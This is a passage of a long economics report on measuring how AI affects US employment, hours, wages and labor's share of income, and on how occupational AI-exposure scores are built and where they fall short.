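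- They find that the growing share of people with prison records made a modest contribution, as did higher minimum wages.

The figure for robots relies on the 2017 working paper. Using the published estimate of 3.3 jobs per robot lowers it to about 0.25 points, which would narrow the gap between robots and the causes ranked below them. The ranking also treats the causes as separate, although they overlap. A machinist who lost his job to imports and then went onto disability benefits might have kept looking for work if the benefits had not existed, so he could be counted under both causes. The order still suggests that weaker demand for labor mattered more than disability benefits.

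Total employment hid some of the manufacturing job losses for years. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016), whose work Abraham and Kearney review, found that growth in housing-related jobs made up for almost all of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. They estimate that the decline of manufacturing, which became visible when the housing boom ended, accounted for roughly 40 percent of the fall in employment between 2007 and 2011. A boom in data center construction could hide losses of office work in the same way until the building stopped.

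### How far these lessons apply to AI

Factory work was concentrated in particular towns, but Brookings points out that clerical and administrative jobs, many of them highly exposed to AI, are spread fairly evenly across the country. This may help displaced workers, who could find other employers nearby instead of living in a town where the main industry has closed.

Comparing areas can reveal AI's effect on employment only if some areas are much more exposed than others. If AI lowered the employment ratio by 2 points in every commuting zone, the comparison would find no effect. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their own work would miss any effect that imports had on the whole country equally, because it would be counted as part of the national trend. So a local study that found no effect of AI would be weak evidence that there was none.

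Local estimates can also overstate national losses, as the robot study shows. National losses depend heavily on whether demand grows elsewhere. Autor and colleagues note that the United States and Britain lost many factory jobs to Chinese competition, but Germany and Switzerland lost fewer because they sold more to China in return. In Japan, some areas with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper parts.

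The workers at risk also differ, since AI can do much of the work of people with degrees, whereas imports mostly hurt people without them. For every $1,000 of imports per worker, the employment ratio fell by 1.11 points among people who had never gone to college and by 0.42 points among those who had. The college group lost about as many factory jobs relative to its size, but other local industries appear to have hired some of those workers. Fewer displaced workers may find jobs this way if AI reduces demand in those industries at the same time.

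Among people who ended up without work, education made little difference to whether they kept looking for a job or left the labor force. Leaving the labor force accounted for 75 percent of the fall in employment among people without college and 72 percent among people with at least some college. Graduates displaced by AI may therefore also stop looking for work, in which case the unemployment rate would not count them.

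The spread of computers may be a closer precedent than imports or robots, because it affected clerical work directly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared areas with more and less routine work, in offices as well as factories, between 1980 and 2007. Abraham and Kearney report that the overall employment ratio did not change significantly in areas with more routine work, since other kinds of jobs grew as routine ones disappeared. But this combined figure hid a decline among women, whose employment ratio fell by 1.8 points per decade in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 25th.

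## Hours worked

The studies of imports and robots mostly counted people with and without jobs. But an employer who needs less labor can also cut hours and keep everyone on, which leaves employment counts unchanged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed in the household survey if they did any paid work in the survey week, and includes them in the payroll survey if they were paid for even one hour of the pay period.

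The total amount of work in the economy depends on hours as well as jobs:

total hours = population × employment ratio × hours per worker

In October 2026, 59.35 percent of 275.7 million adults had a job. With the average workweek of 34.4 hours, that makes about 5.6 billion hours a week. If the week shrank by half an hour, the economy would lose 82 million hours, as much as if 2.4 million people had lost their jobs:

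163.6 million × 0.5 ÷ 34.4 = 2.4 million

If 2.4 million people had lost their jobs and looked for new ones, the unemployment rate would have risen from 4.1 to 5.5 percent. Cutting the average workweek by half an hour instead would leave the rate at 4.1 percent.

The 2.4 million figure is rough because the 34.4-hour average covers only private payroll jobs. For those 136 million jobs alone, a half-hour drop in the average workweek is equivalent to losing 2.0 million jobs. The higher figure is based on the assumption that hours fall by the same proportion for government workers and the self-employed.

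The smallest change in the published workweek, a tenth of an hour, is equivalent in total hours to nearly 400,000 private jobs. That is more than twice the 165,000 jobs that the Bureau first reported for October, a figure that got far more attention.

### The main measures

| Measure | Latest value | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours per private payroll job | 34.4 (November 2026) | 34.2 (October 2025) |
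| Index of total weekly hours in private payroll jobs (2007 = 100) | 117.4 (October 2026) | 115.9 (October 2025) |
| Average weekly hours per person at work, outside farming | 38.0 (October 2026) | – |
| Average weekly hours per adult, with or without a job | 21.6 (October 2026) | – |
| People working part time for economic reasons | 4.46 million (November 2026) | 5.49 million (November 2025) |

Total private hours grew by 1.3 percent in the year to October 2026. The number of jobs grew by 0.7 percent and the average workweek by 0.6 percent, so nearly half of the added hours came from longer workweeks, which a job count leaves out. If AI were causing widespread cuts in hours, total hours should have grown more slowly than the number of jobs.

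The 38.0-hour figure comes from the household survey, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work in nonagricultural industries by class of worker* (2026). It is higher than the payroll figure partly because it adds up the hours from all of a person's jobs and leaves out people who were away from work for the whole week.

Hours per adult is the least likely of these measures to hide the effects of AI, because it falls when someone loses a job, leaves the labor force or works a shorter week. Anyone can calculate it from the Bureau's monthly tables: 156.8 million people at work × 38.0 hours ÷ 275.7 million adults = 21.6 hours a week. The inputs are not seasonally adjusted, so each month should be compared with the same month of another year. Aging also lowers the figure, as it does the overall employment ratio, so a version for ages 25 to 54 would be better.

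### Involuntary part-time work

The number of people working part time for economic reasons (involuntary part-time workers) is a better guide to hours than U-6, which combines them with people who have no job.

The count of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell by 8 percent in November 2026 and was 19 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). The yearly fall overstates the improvement because the count was unusually high in November 2025, after jumping by 909,000 in two months, well beyond the margin of error of 419,000. The November 2026 count is only about 3 percent lower than in September 2025, just before the jump, and slightly higher than the 4.36 million of December 2024.

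The survey also records why people work part time. Of the two main reasons, "slack work" means an employer has cut the hours of existing staff, while "could only find part-time work" suggests weak hiring. Slack work accounted for only about a third of the jump in late 2025, which suggests that a lack of full-time openings mattered more and fits that year's hiring freeze. At the time, however, the labor economist Aaron Sojourner said that employers were "cutting hours instead of cutting staff" (quoted in S&P Global, 2025). The brief jump in October 2026 did come from slack work.

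Involuntary part-time work is also concentrated in certain industries. In October 2026 it affected 805,000 of the 12.7 million people at work in leisure and hospitality, or 6.3 percent. In finance it affected 64,000 of 10.0 million, or 0.6 percent. Restaurants and hotels can change schedules from week to week, while banks and insurers pay many of their staff a salary. This indicator would therefore respond quickly to weaker demand for waiters but might hardly move if demand for financial analysts fell. A lasting rise in finance would stand out because the rate is so low, though the 64,000 probably represent a few dozen survey respondents at most.

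Another limitation is that the survey defines full-time work as 35 hours or more a week, so someone whose week shrinks from 45 hours to 36 still counts as full time. The half-hour cut in the example above would push few people below the cutoff, so the count of involuntary part-time workers would barely change.

### What distorts the hours figures

Second jobs lower the average hours per job. Suppose a bank cuts a clerk from 40 hours to 30, and she takes a 10-hour evening job. She works as much as before, but the payroll survey now counts two jobs averaging 20 hours each. In October, 8.8 million people had more than one job. Their share of all workers stayed between 5.3 and 5.5 percent from June to October, so second jobs cannot explain much of the recent movement in hours.

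A bigger problem for tracking AI's effects is that the payroll survey measures paid time, which includes paid holidays and sick leave but not unpaid overtime. An auditor whose salary covers a 40-hour week adds 40 hours to the total whether she works 32 or 55. Her recorded hours don't change if AI lets her finish her work on Thursday, or if her employer then gives her a departed colleague's clients. The household survey can catch both changes because it asks how long people actually worked, but it depends on their memory, and many may simply answer 40.

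Severe weather affects average hours more than job counts, because workers drop out of the payroll count only if they go unpaid for the entire pay period. Some people also work longer, for instance to clear up after a storm. The household survey counts full-time workers who had a short week because of bad weather, so analysts can check whether weather caused a sudden drop in hours.

The national average also depends on the mix of industries. In October people at work averaged 39.4 hours in finance and 32.4 in leisure and hospitality. If AI displaced finance workers and they took jobs in hotels and restaurants with the usual hours there, the national average would fall even if no employer shortened anyone's schedule. But about 2.2 million people would have to move this way to lower the average by a tenth of an hour, so changes in the mix are more likely to affect long-run trends than monthly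 figures.

Average hours per worker can also rise when demand for labor falls, masking the fall much as average pay can. If a million hotel and restaurant workers lost their jobs, average hours among everyone still at work would rise slightly, because those million had worked shorter weeks than the rest.

### What studies of AI and hours have found

Two versions of the same study reached opposite results. The 2025 version, by Dominski and Lee, rated how much of each occupation's work AI could do, from 0 to 100, and compared outcomes in late 2022 and early 2023 with those two years later. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), its main estimates were that a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job, a 0.93-point lower share of full-time workers, and a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Lund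 and colleagues describe this as some of the first evidence that such scores predict what happens to workers.

The November 2026 revision of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) no longer supports those results. It uses new exposure scores, compares the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, and adjusts for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce. The table gives the estimated effect of a 12-point larger rise in exposure, roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation.

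| Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours in the main job | +0.20 | 0.09 |
| Share working part time | −0.74 points | 0.25 |
| Number of workers | −1.9 percent | 1.5 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.16 points | 0.12 |
| Number of workers under 30 | −8.2 percent | 1.9 |

Total employment and unemployment showed no statistically significant change, and hours rose by 12 minutes a week. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The newer version is better evidence because it covers a longer period and includes this check. But the result changed sign between versions, so it probably depends heavily on choices about scoring and timing.

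Dominski and colleagues attribute the longer hours to changes in who holds these jobs and in the mix of full-time and part-time positions. The increase does not mean that AI made individual people work more. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations, while the number of workers under 30 fell. Average hours therefore rose while young people were finding it harder to get into these occupations. The young workers who remained had about the same weekly hours as before, so total hours worked by people under 30 in these occupations also fell by roughly 8 percent.

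Most of the decline was among young people without a degree, and customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of it. Unemployment among young workers in the exposed occupations did not rise. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone a call center never hired does not count as an unemployed customer service representative.

The 8 percent figure depends on data from the first half of 2026, since comparisons that end in 2025 give only 3 to 5 percent. Adjusting for each occupation's rate of remote work can also cut the estimate by up to half. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the decline.

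*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), cited by Brookings, found that exposure to AI raises working hours and lowers employees' satisfaction. Hours possibly rise because AI makes each hour of work more productive, so employers want more hours from the people they keep. Employers could still want less labor overall. If a firm replaces two analysts working 38 hours each with one analyst who uses AI and works 46, average hours rise by 21 percent while total hours fall by 39 percent.

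### Where the saved time goes

American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. In a 34.4-hour week, that is 29 to 45 minutes, about the size of the half-hour cut equivalent to 2.4 million jobs. The saving would reduce measured hours only if people used it to work shorter weeks. They could instead use the time to produce more, do the same work more carefully or take longer breaks.

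The hours data suggest that little of the saved time has become time off. In Dominski and colleagues' figures, average weekly hours in the main job fell by about 14 minutes between early 2023 and early 2026. But hours held up better in the occupations where AI's abilities grew most, the opposite of what would happen if AI were shortening people's work weeks. Reported time savings may also be larger than the real ones. Most of the studies of firms that Brookings reviews found productivity benefits, but one found that AI made software developers slower.

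### How to interpret a fall in hours

A shorter average work week can be good or bad news. Employers may need less labor because AI does part of the work or because customers are buying less. They may also divide the same work among more people, for instance by hiring two receptionists for 20 hours each instead of one for 40. Or workers may choose more free time because they can afford it. Brookings points out that AI could affect that choice directly by making leisure more appealing. AI could also increase hours if it took over household chores and left people more time for paid work.

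The table shows what to expect from other figures in each case.

| Why the average week gets shorter | Total hours | Hourly pay after inflation | Reasons for part-time work | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does part of the work | Fall | Flat or falling | More slack work | Rises |
| Customers buy less | Fall | Flat or falling | More slack work | Flat or falling |
| Employers divide work among more people | Little change | Little change | More people who could only find part-time work | Little change |
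| Workers choose more free time | Fall | Usually rising | More personal reasons | Flat or rising |

When hours fall, output per hour helps show whether the cause is AI or an ordinary slump. Suppose an insurer's staff process 1,000 claims in 1,000 hours. If AI lets them process 1,000 claims in 950 hours, output per hour rises by about 5 percent. If customers file only 950 claims and the staff work 950 hours, output per hour stays the same. But it can also rise when people choose shorter weeks and use AI to get the same amount done, so analysts also need data on pay and the reasons for part-time work. A calculation based on payroll hours will understate the gain if salaried staff work less while the payroll survey still records 40 hours.

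Recent figures do not match any of the four cases, because the average workweek has become slightly longer. Rainey reports that hourly pay rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, to $38.10, while prices rose about 3.7 percent. This fall in real pay would be a stronger warning about demand if hours were falling too.

Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed told Marketplace that employers are giving their staff more hours because it is faster and cheaper than hiring. Ullrich expects them to hire once staff start turning down extra hours. Guy Berger expects those jobs to go first to people who have been unemployed for a while and only later to people who have stopped looking. If AI lets existing staff take on more work, employers could put off hiring for longer. Average hours per worker would then look healthy while people without jobs kept waiting. Hours per adult would show whether total work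 was keeping up with the population.

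## Wages and labor's share of income

A firm that needs less labor can also keep the same people on the same hours and pay them less. The unemployment rate, the employment ratio and average hours would stay the same. Only figures on pay and on the share of income that goes to workers could reveal the change.

### When pay falls instead of jobs

Suppose an hour of a paralegal's work is worth $40 to a law firm, which pays her $36. AI then takes over enough of the work that her hour is worth only $32. The firm now loses money at the old wage, so either her pay falls or the job ends. She stays if her best alternative (another job, early retirement, time with her children) is worth $28 an hour to her, since both sides gain from any wage between $28 and $32, but she leaves if it is worth $34.

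Sometimes the wage cannot fall far enough. A minimum wage or union contract may set a floor above $32, and many employers avoid cutting pay because it damages morale and their best people may quit. In these cases employers cut the job instead, and the loss can appear in the employment figures. Inflation makes it easier to cut real pay, however. At the current inflation rate of 3.7 percent, an employer who freezes pay for three years cuts its real value by 10 percent.

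The example assumes that pay roughly follows what the work is worth. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that employers often have the power to pay much less than that, because changing jobs means a new commute, new childcare and perhaps new health insurance. If the firm had been paying the paralegal $30 for work worth $40, it could keep her on at $30 even after AI lowered the value of her work to $35. If AI instead raised that value to $50, the firm might still pay her $30, so she would keep the same job and wage but receive a smaller share of what she produces.

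### The labor share formula

The labor share is the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits. For a business, or for all businesses together, it is total compensation divided by the value of output. Dividing both by the number of hours worked gives a more useful version:

labor share = hourly compensation ÷ (price of output × output per hour)

If labor productivity (output per hour) rises by 3 percent and hourly compensation by 1 percent, both measured in the same prices, a labor share of 60 percent falls to 60 × 1.01 ÷ 1.03 = 58.8 percent. Labor's share is then 1.2 percentage points lower even though workers are 1 percent better off.

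News reports usually adjust pay for consumer prices, whereas the labor share depends on the prices that businesses charge. If imported oil becomes more expensive, workers can buy less with their pay, but the labor share changes only if domestic businesses raise their prices faster than their labor costs rise.

### Why automation lowers the share

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the effect of automation with a model in which people do some of the tasks in production and machines or software do the rest. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) distinguishes three effects. Automation displaces people from tasks, it raises productivity, and new tasks in which people have an advantage bring some of the work back.

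In a simple version, there are 100 tasks and each receives 1 percent of all spending. People do 60 of them, so the labor share is 60 percent. Machines then take over three of those 60 tasks.

| | Tasks people do | Output | Labor share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100 | 60% | 60.0 |
| Machines take three tasks and save a lot | 57 | 110 | 57% | 62.7 |
| Machines take three tasks and save little | 57 | 102 | 57% | 58.1 |
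| Machines save a lot, and three new human tasks replace three machine tasks | 60 | 110 | 60% | 66.0 |

The labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent no matter how much the machines save, but total pay also depends on output. If output rises by 10 percent, total pay rises by 4.5 percent, which is enough for 1.5 percent more hours at 3 percent higher hourly pay. If output rises by only 2 percent, total pay falls by 3 percent. Output must grow by 5.3 percent (60 ÷ 57 ≈ 1.053) to keep total pay unchanged.

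So a falling labor share doesn't show that workers are worse off or that there are fewer jobs. The example assumes that each task keeps its share of spending. If the automated tasks become so cheap that people spend less on them in total, labor's share falls by less.

New tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor in this model. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Assumptions about new tasks also largely determine forecasts. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share eventually settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation.

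*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI raises real wages but lowers labor's share of income. In its main scenario, 10 percent more AI lowers the share by 1 percent, from 53 to about 52.5 percent. But that scenario assumes AI accounts for a fifth of all income, so it describes an economy far more dependent on AI than today's.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a lower labor share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the American share raises wages by 2.4 percent, and that the declining share contributed 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They assume competitive markets and accept that wages would fall if the share dropped because firms gained market power.

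The 2.4 percent figure is doubtful for another reason, which is that it depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest case of their model, a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes wages by this percentage:

labor share × ln(capital per hour of work) − 1

With a share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the estimate is a 2.2 percent rise in wages, but writing the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars changes it to a 2.0 percent fall. The choice of units cannot affect anyone's pay, so neither the size nor the direction of the estimate is reliable. The weaker claim, that wages can rise while the share falls, follows from the arithmetic in the table alone.

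### The current share and its long decline

The official American labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960. According to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), the share hovered around 63 percent until the end of the 20th century. It fell from the early 2000s, leveled off in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic.

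Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.4 percent and hourly compensation by 4.2 percent, or 0.7 percent after adjusting for consumer price inflation. If businesses raised their prices as fast as consumer prices rose, the labor share fell by about 0.9 points over the year.

Much of the recent fall in labor's share came from inflation. In its first estimates for the second quarter, released in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent while real hourly compensation fell at a rate of 3.1 percent. The fall in real pay therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the gap between productivity growth and real pay growth. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. AI may have made it harder for workers to win raises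 that kept up with prices, but the labor share cannot show whether it did.

Another widely reported figure is even lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites Commerce Department data on pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The measure differs from the official share mainly because it covers the whole economy and excludes all self-employed people's earnings from labor income.

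### Disputes over how to measure it

The choice of definition affects the measured level of the labor share far more than a year of AI is likely to. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) shows that the US accounts for 2019 give three very different figures, depending on the definition used.

| Definition | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic product | 11,448 ÷ 21,521 | 53.2% |
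| The same, leaving taxes on production and self-employment income out of the total | 11,448 ÷ 18,487 | 61.9% |
| The same, also leaving out depreciation | 11,448 ÷ 15,007 | 76.3% |

Self-employment income complicates the measurement of labor's share because it mixes pay with returns on property. A driver who owns her car earns income from both her time and the car, but the accounts record a single sum. The second row of the table splits such income in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. The official share instead values self-employed people's hours at the hourly pay of employees, which could hide an effect of AI. If a copywriter earning $40 an hour loses her job and freelances for $20, the official method still counts her hours at an employee's pay.

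Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they wear out or become obsolete. The gross labor share counts depreciation as income, which makes the share lower, and depreciation has grown because computers and software lose value quickly. Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and loses $10 to depreciation. It then buys AI chips that raise output to $105 and depreciation to $15. The gross labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent. But the owners still have $30 after wages and depreciation, and the labor share net of depreciation is still 67 percent.

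Measuring labor's share of net output, which excludes depreciation, instead of gross output can remove the long decline. The think tank CEPR (2024) calculates that workers received 67.7 percent of corporations' net output in 1947 and 67.8 percent in 2023. Karabarbounis prefers the gross share for studying production and notes that official depreciation figures are estimates. The gross share is better for detecting changes in how firms use labor, but the net share is a better guide to whether owners are gaining at workers' expense.

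Including housing lowers the measured labor share because almost all of housing's output counts as capital income, including the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. The official share excludes owner-occupied housing. Treating software or research as an investment instead of a running cost also lowers the labor share, because it raises measured output but not pay. Karabarbounis defends this treatment because such assets earn returns later, though other economists disagree.

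The table gives Karabarbounis's estimates of the decline in percentage points, all before subtracting depreciation.

| Measure | Total change, 1946–2022 | Change per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employment income split like other income | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, self-employed people assumed to earn employees' hourly pay | −9.3 | −2.3 |
| Whole economy without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
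| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

The gross measures differ on how much labor's share fell over the whole period, but all have fallen since the mid-1990s. That decline is unlikely to be an artifact of how statisticians treat housing or the self-employed.

The cause of the decline in labor's share of income is harder to establish. Dominant firms can lower the share without automating. If a company raises its prices by 10 percent and its workers' pay and output stay the same, a 60 percent share falls to 54.5 percent, just as it would if output per hour rose by 10 percent with no increase in pay or prices. Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause because the share fell in 16 of 20 American industries and in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, but acknowledges that this is not necessarily the dominant view. The Economic Policy Institute blames policies that weakened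 workers' bargaining power. It points to the late 1990s, when productivity grew quickly and most workers' pay rose too because unemployment was low.

### Is AI moving the share?

Most of the decline happened before generative AI existed, which suggests that AI is not the main explanation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low came mostly from a decade of older automation, cost control and capital spending. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes, finds that companies' return on capital has been higher since the pandemic, which also suggests a change that began before most firms used AI.

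The New York Fed finds that the recent decline in labor's share resembles those around earlier recessions, and it sees little evidence that this one will turn out differently. It also finds that the decline comes from falling shares within industries, not from growth in industries that need few workers. However, the bank's breakdown by industry ends in 2024, so it cannot rule out an effect of AI in 2025 or 2026. The bank's research director, Athreya (2026), describes the effects so far as muted in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay. The Dallas Fed economist Davis (2026) sees effects in both directions in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*.

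AI could also lower labor's share without replacing anyone, by raising the profits of the companies that sell it. American business output is very roughly $24 trillion a year. If chipmakers and cloud providers earned an additional $200 billion in profit on new sales, the labor share would fall by about 0.4 points even if none of their customers cut jobs or wages. Daco says AI has so far delivered only a greater concentration of profits. An analyst who saw the share fall would therefore need to know whether it fell among the firms that use AI or only among those that supply it.

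### The labor share as an early warning

The labor share is a poor early indicator because it is published quarterly and with a delay, and its revisions are large compared with the changes of interest. The revised figure for July to September 2026 came out on December 8. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, but by August the figure was 53.7 percent. That revision of 0.4 percentage points is nearly half of the estimated fall over the past year.

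The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises the productivity and compensation figures used to calculate labor's share. In December it raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent and lowered its estimate of second-quarter growth in hourly compensation by one percentage point. These are annualized rates, which multiply one quarter's change by about four, so growth measured over a full year is much steadier.

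The labor share can rise in a recession, so anyone watching only this figure could conclude that workers were doing better while they were losing jobs and pay. Before 2000, the share typically rose in a recession because firms' sales fell faster than their payrolls, then fell during the recovery and rose again later. If AI displaced enough people to cause a recession in which output fell by 3 percent and total pay by 1 percent, the share would rise from 52.7 to 53.8 percent.

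It is also hard to tell whether a fall in the labor share will last. Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog, notes that the declines of the early 1980s and early 1990s both reversed within several years. The decline of the early 2000s looked similar at first but did not reverse. The labor share is more useful for judging who gains from AI over five or ten years than for deciding whether workers need help now.

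### Faster signals from pay

Average hourly earnings, from the monthly payroll survey, fell by about 0.7 percent after inflation in the year to November 2026, while real hourly compensation rose by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter. The periods differ slightly, and compensation covers more, including benefits, bonuses and some stock options. Large payments to a few executives or engineers can raise average compensation even when most people's pay is falling behind prices. Hourly earnings are closer to what an ordinary worker receives, though they are also an average.

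Neither figure can separate the effects of AI from those of an increase in oil prices. Pay by occupation helps, because an oil shock should reduce the real pay of nurses and paralegals about equally, while AI should affect them differently. But the detailed official figures are annual, and each release combines several years of responses, so a sudden drop would appear only gradually.

Starting pay should react to AI sooner than average pay, because an employer who won't cut the pay of existing staff can still offer new recruits less. October's 5.4 million hires equaled about 3 percent of all jobs. If every new recruit had received 10 percent less than before, average pay would have fallen by only about 0.3 percent that month, which is easy to mistake for noise. There is no official monthly series for starting pay. Job advertisements are the quickest substitute, but many don't include a wage,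 and an employer who stops hiring juniors no longer advertises junior pay.

### How job losses can raise average pay

Average pay changes when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody gets a raise. This is called composition bias. For example, an accounting firm with ten senior staff on $60 an hour and ten juniors on $25 pays an average of $42.50. If it stops hiring and four juniors leave, the average rises 10 percent, to $46.88. If the firm also cuts everyone's pay by 2 percent, the average is still 8 percent higher than before.

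The effect is large enough to distort the national figures. If a million private-sector workers on $20 an hour had lost their jobs in October, average hourly earnings would have risen by about 13 cents, assuming they worked average hours. The actual increase that month was 14 cents, which looked like ordinary wage growth. If the million had earned $70 an hour, the average would have fallen by about 24 cents. AI could displace both call center staff and software engineers. The two effects would then partly cancel, and average pay could look normal.

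The labor share avoids this problem because total pay falls when anyone loses a job, whatever their wage. For hourly pay, the usual remedy is to hold the mix of jobs or workers constant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index does this every quarter by following the cost of a fixed set of jobs. The Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker compares what the same people earned a year apart. It leaves out anyone without a job at either point, such as a graduate still looking for a first job or a claims adjuster who has stopped working. A steady reading on the tracker would mean only that people who kept working were still getting their usual raises.

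## Scores of how exposed occupations are to AI

The indicators covered so far can show that demand for labor has fallen, but not that AI is the cause. To investigate this, researchers compare occupations that have high exposure scores with occupations that have low ones. An exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

### How to calculate a score

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with O\*NET, a Labor Department database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then judged what AI could do for each task, using three labels:

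- E0 means that a language model would save little time or would make the result worse.
- E1 means that a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality.
- E2 means that a language model could do this only with additional software built around it.

Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task scores 0.5 and an E0 task scores 0. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores, with tasks that O\*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

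The example below is an invented occupation, an exhibitions assistant at a museum, with three core tasks and two supplemental ones.

| Task | Weight | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to lenders (core) | 2/8 | E1 | 0.250 × 1 = 0.250 |
| Update loan records in the museum's database (core) | 2/8 | E2 | 0.250 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Pack and hang the objects (core) | 2/8 | E0 | 0 |
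| Proofread wall labels (supplemental) | 1/8 | E1 | 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 |
| Book shippers through the museum's own system (supplemental) | 1/8 | E2 | 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.063 |
| Score | | | 0.56 |

The score would be 0.38 if E2 tasks had zero weight and 0.75 if they had full weight. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions, but most later work uses the middle one.

A score of 0.56 does not mean AI could do 56 percent of the job. Suppose the assistant spends half her week packing and hanging, 20 percent on records, 15 percent on letters, 10 percent on shipping and 5 percent on proofreading. Weighted by time, her score is 0.35. If AI exactly halved the time for the two E1 tasks, letters and proofreading, she would save 10 percent of her week. If the museum also bought software that halved the time for the two E2 tasks, records and shipping, she would save 25 percent in total.

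The human raters gave occupations an average score of 0.30, and GPT-4 gave them an average of 0.34. The paper's best-known result is that about 80 percent of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed.

### What people use AI for

A usage measure records what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined the two approaches in a measure for the AI company Anthropic called "observed exposure." A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Anthropic's model, Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they only get help with it. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

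Suppose Claude's users get help with letters like the museum assistant's, leave proofreading entirely to Claude, and rarely use it for her other tasks. Her observed exposure would then be 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.125, less than a quarter of her original score.

In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of the work was theoretically exposed, but observed exposure was 33 percent. In the list CBS News published, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70 percent and data entry keyers at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

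A task that the 2023 scores rate E0 doesn't count toward observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it, so observed exposure is not an independent check on those scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same point about another score that mixes theory with usage data. A zero is also ambiguous because lawyers, for example, may do a task with specialized legal software that Anthropic's data do not cover.

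A more direct approach is to give AI real work and check the results. The Remote Labor Index does this with projects that professionals had done remotely. Lund and colleagues report that AI agents completed only 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably when the index came out in 2025. AI has improved so much since then that this figure is useful only as a starting point. Tests like this do not depend on opinions about what AI could do, but they cover far fewer kinds of work than O\*NET.

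### Whose use the data record

A chatbot's users don't represent the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of use by businesses, but 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations. A usage measure therefore depends on which occupations a company's customers work in as well as on what AI can do.

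Yin and Ogut recalculated Anthropic's ranking using each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of conversations. Statistical assistants, who had been near the top, fell 340 places. Customer service representatives rose 145 places and office clerks 132, and both joined cashiers at the top. But the new ranking seems to favor large occupations. There are far more cashiers than actuaries, but that does not make a cashier's work any easier for AI. The ranking is better suited to finding where large numbers of exposed workers are than to judging how exposed each of them is.

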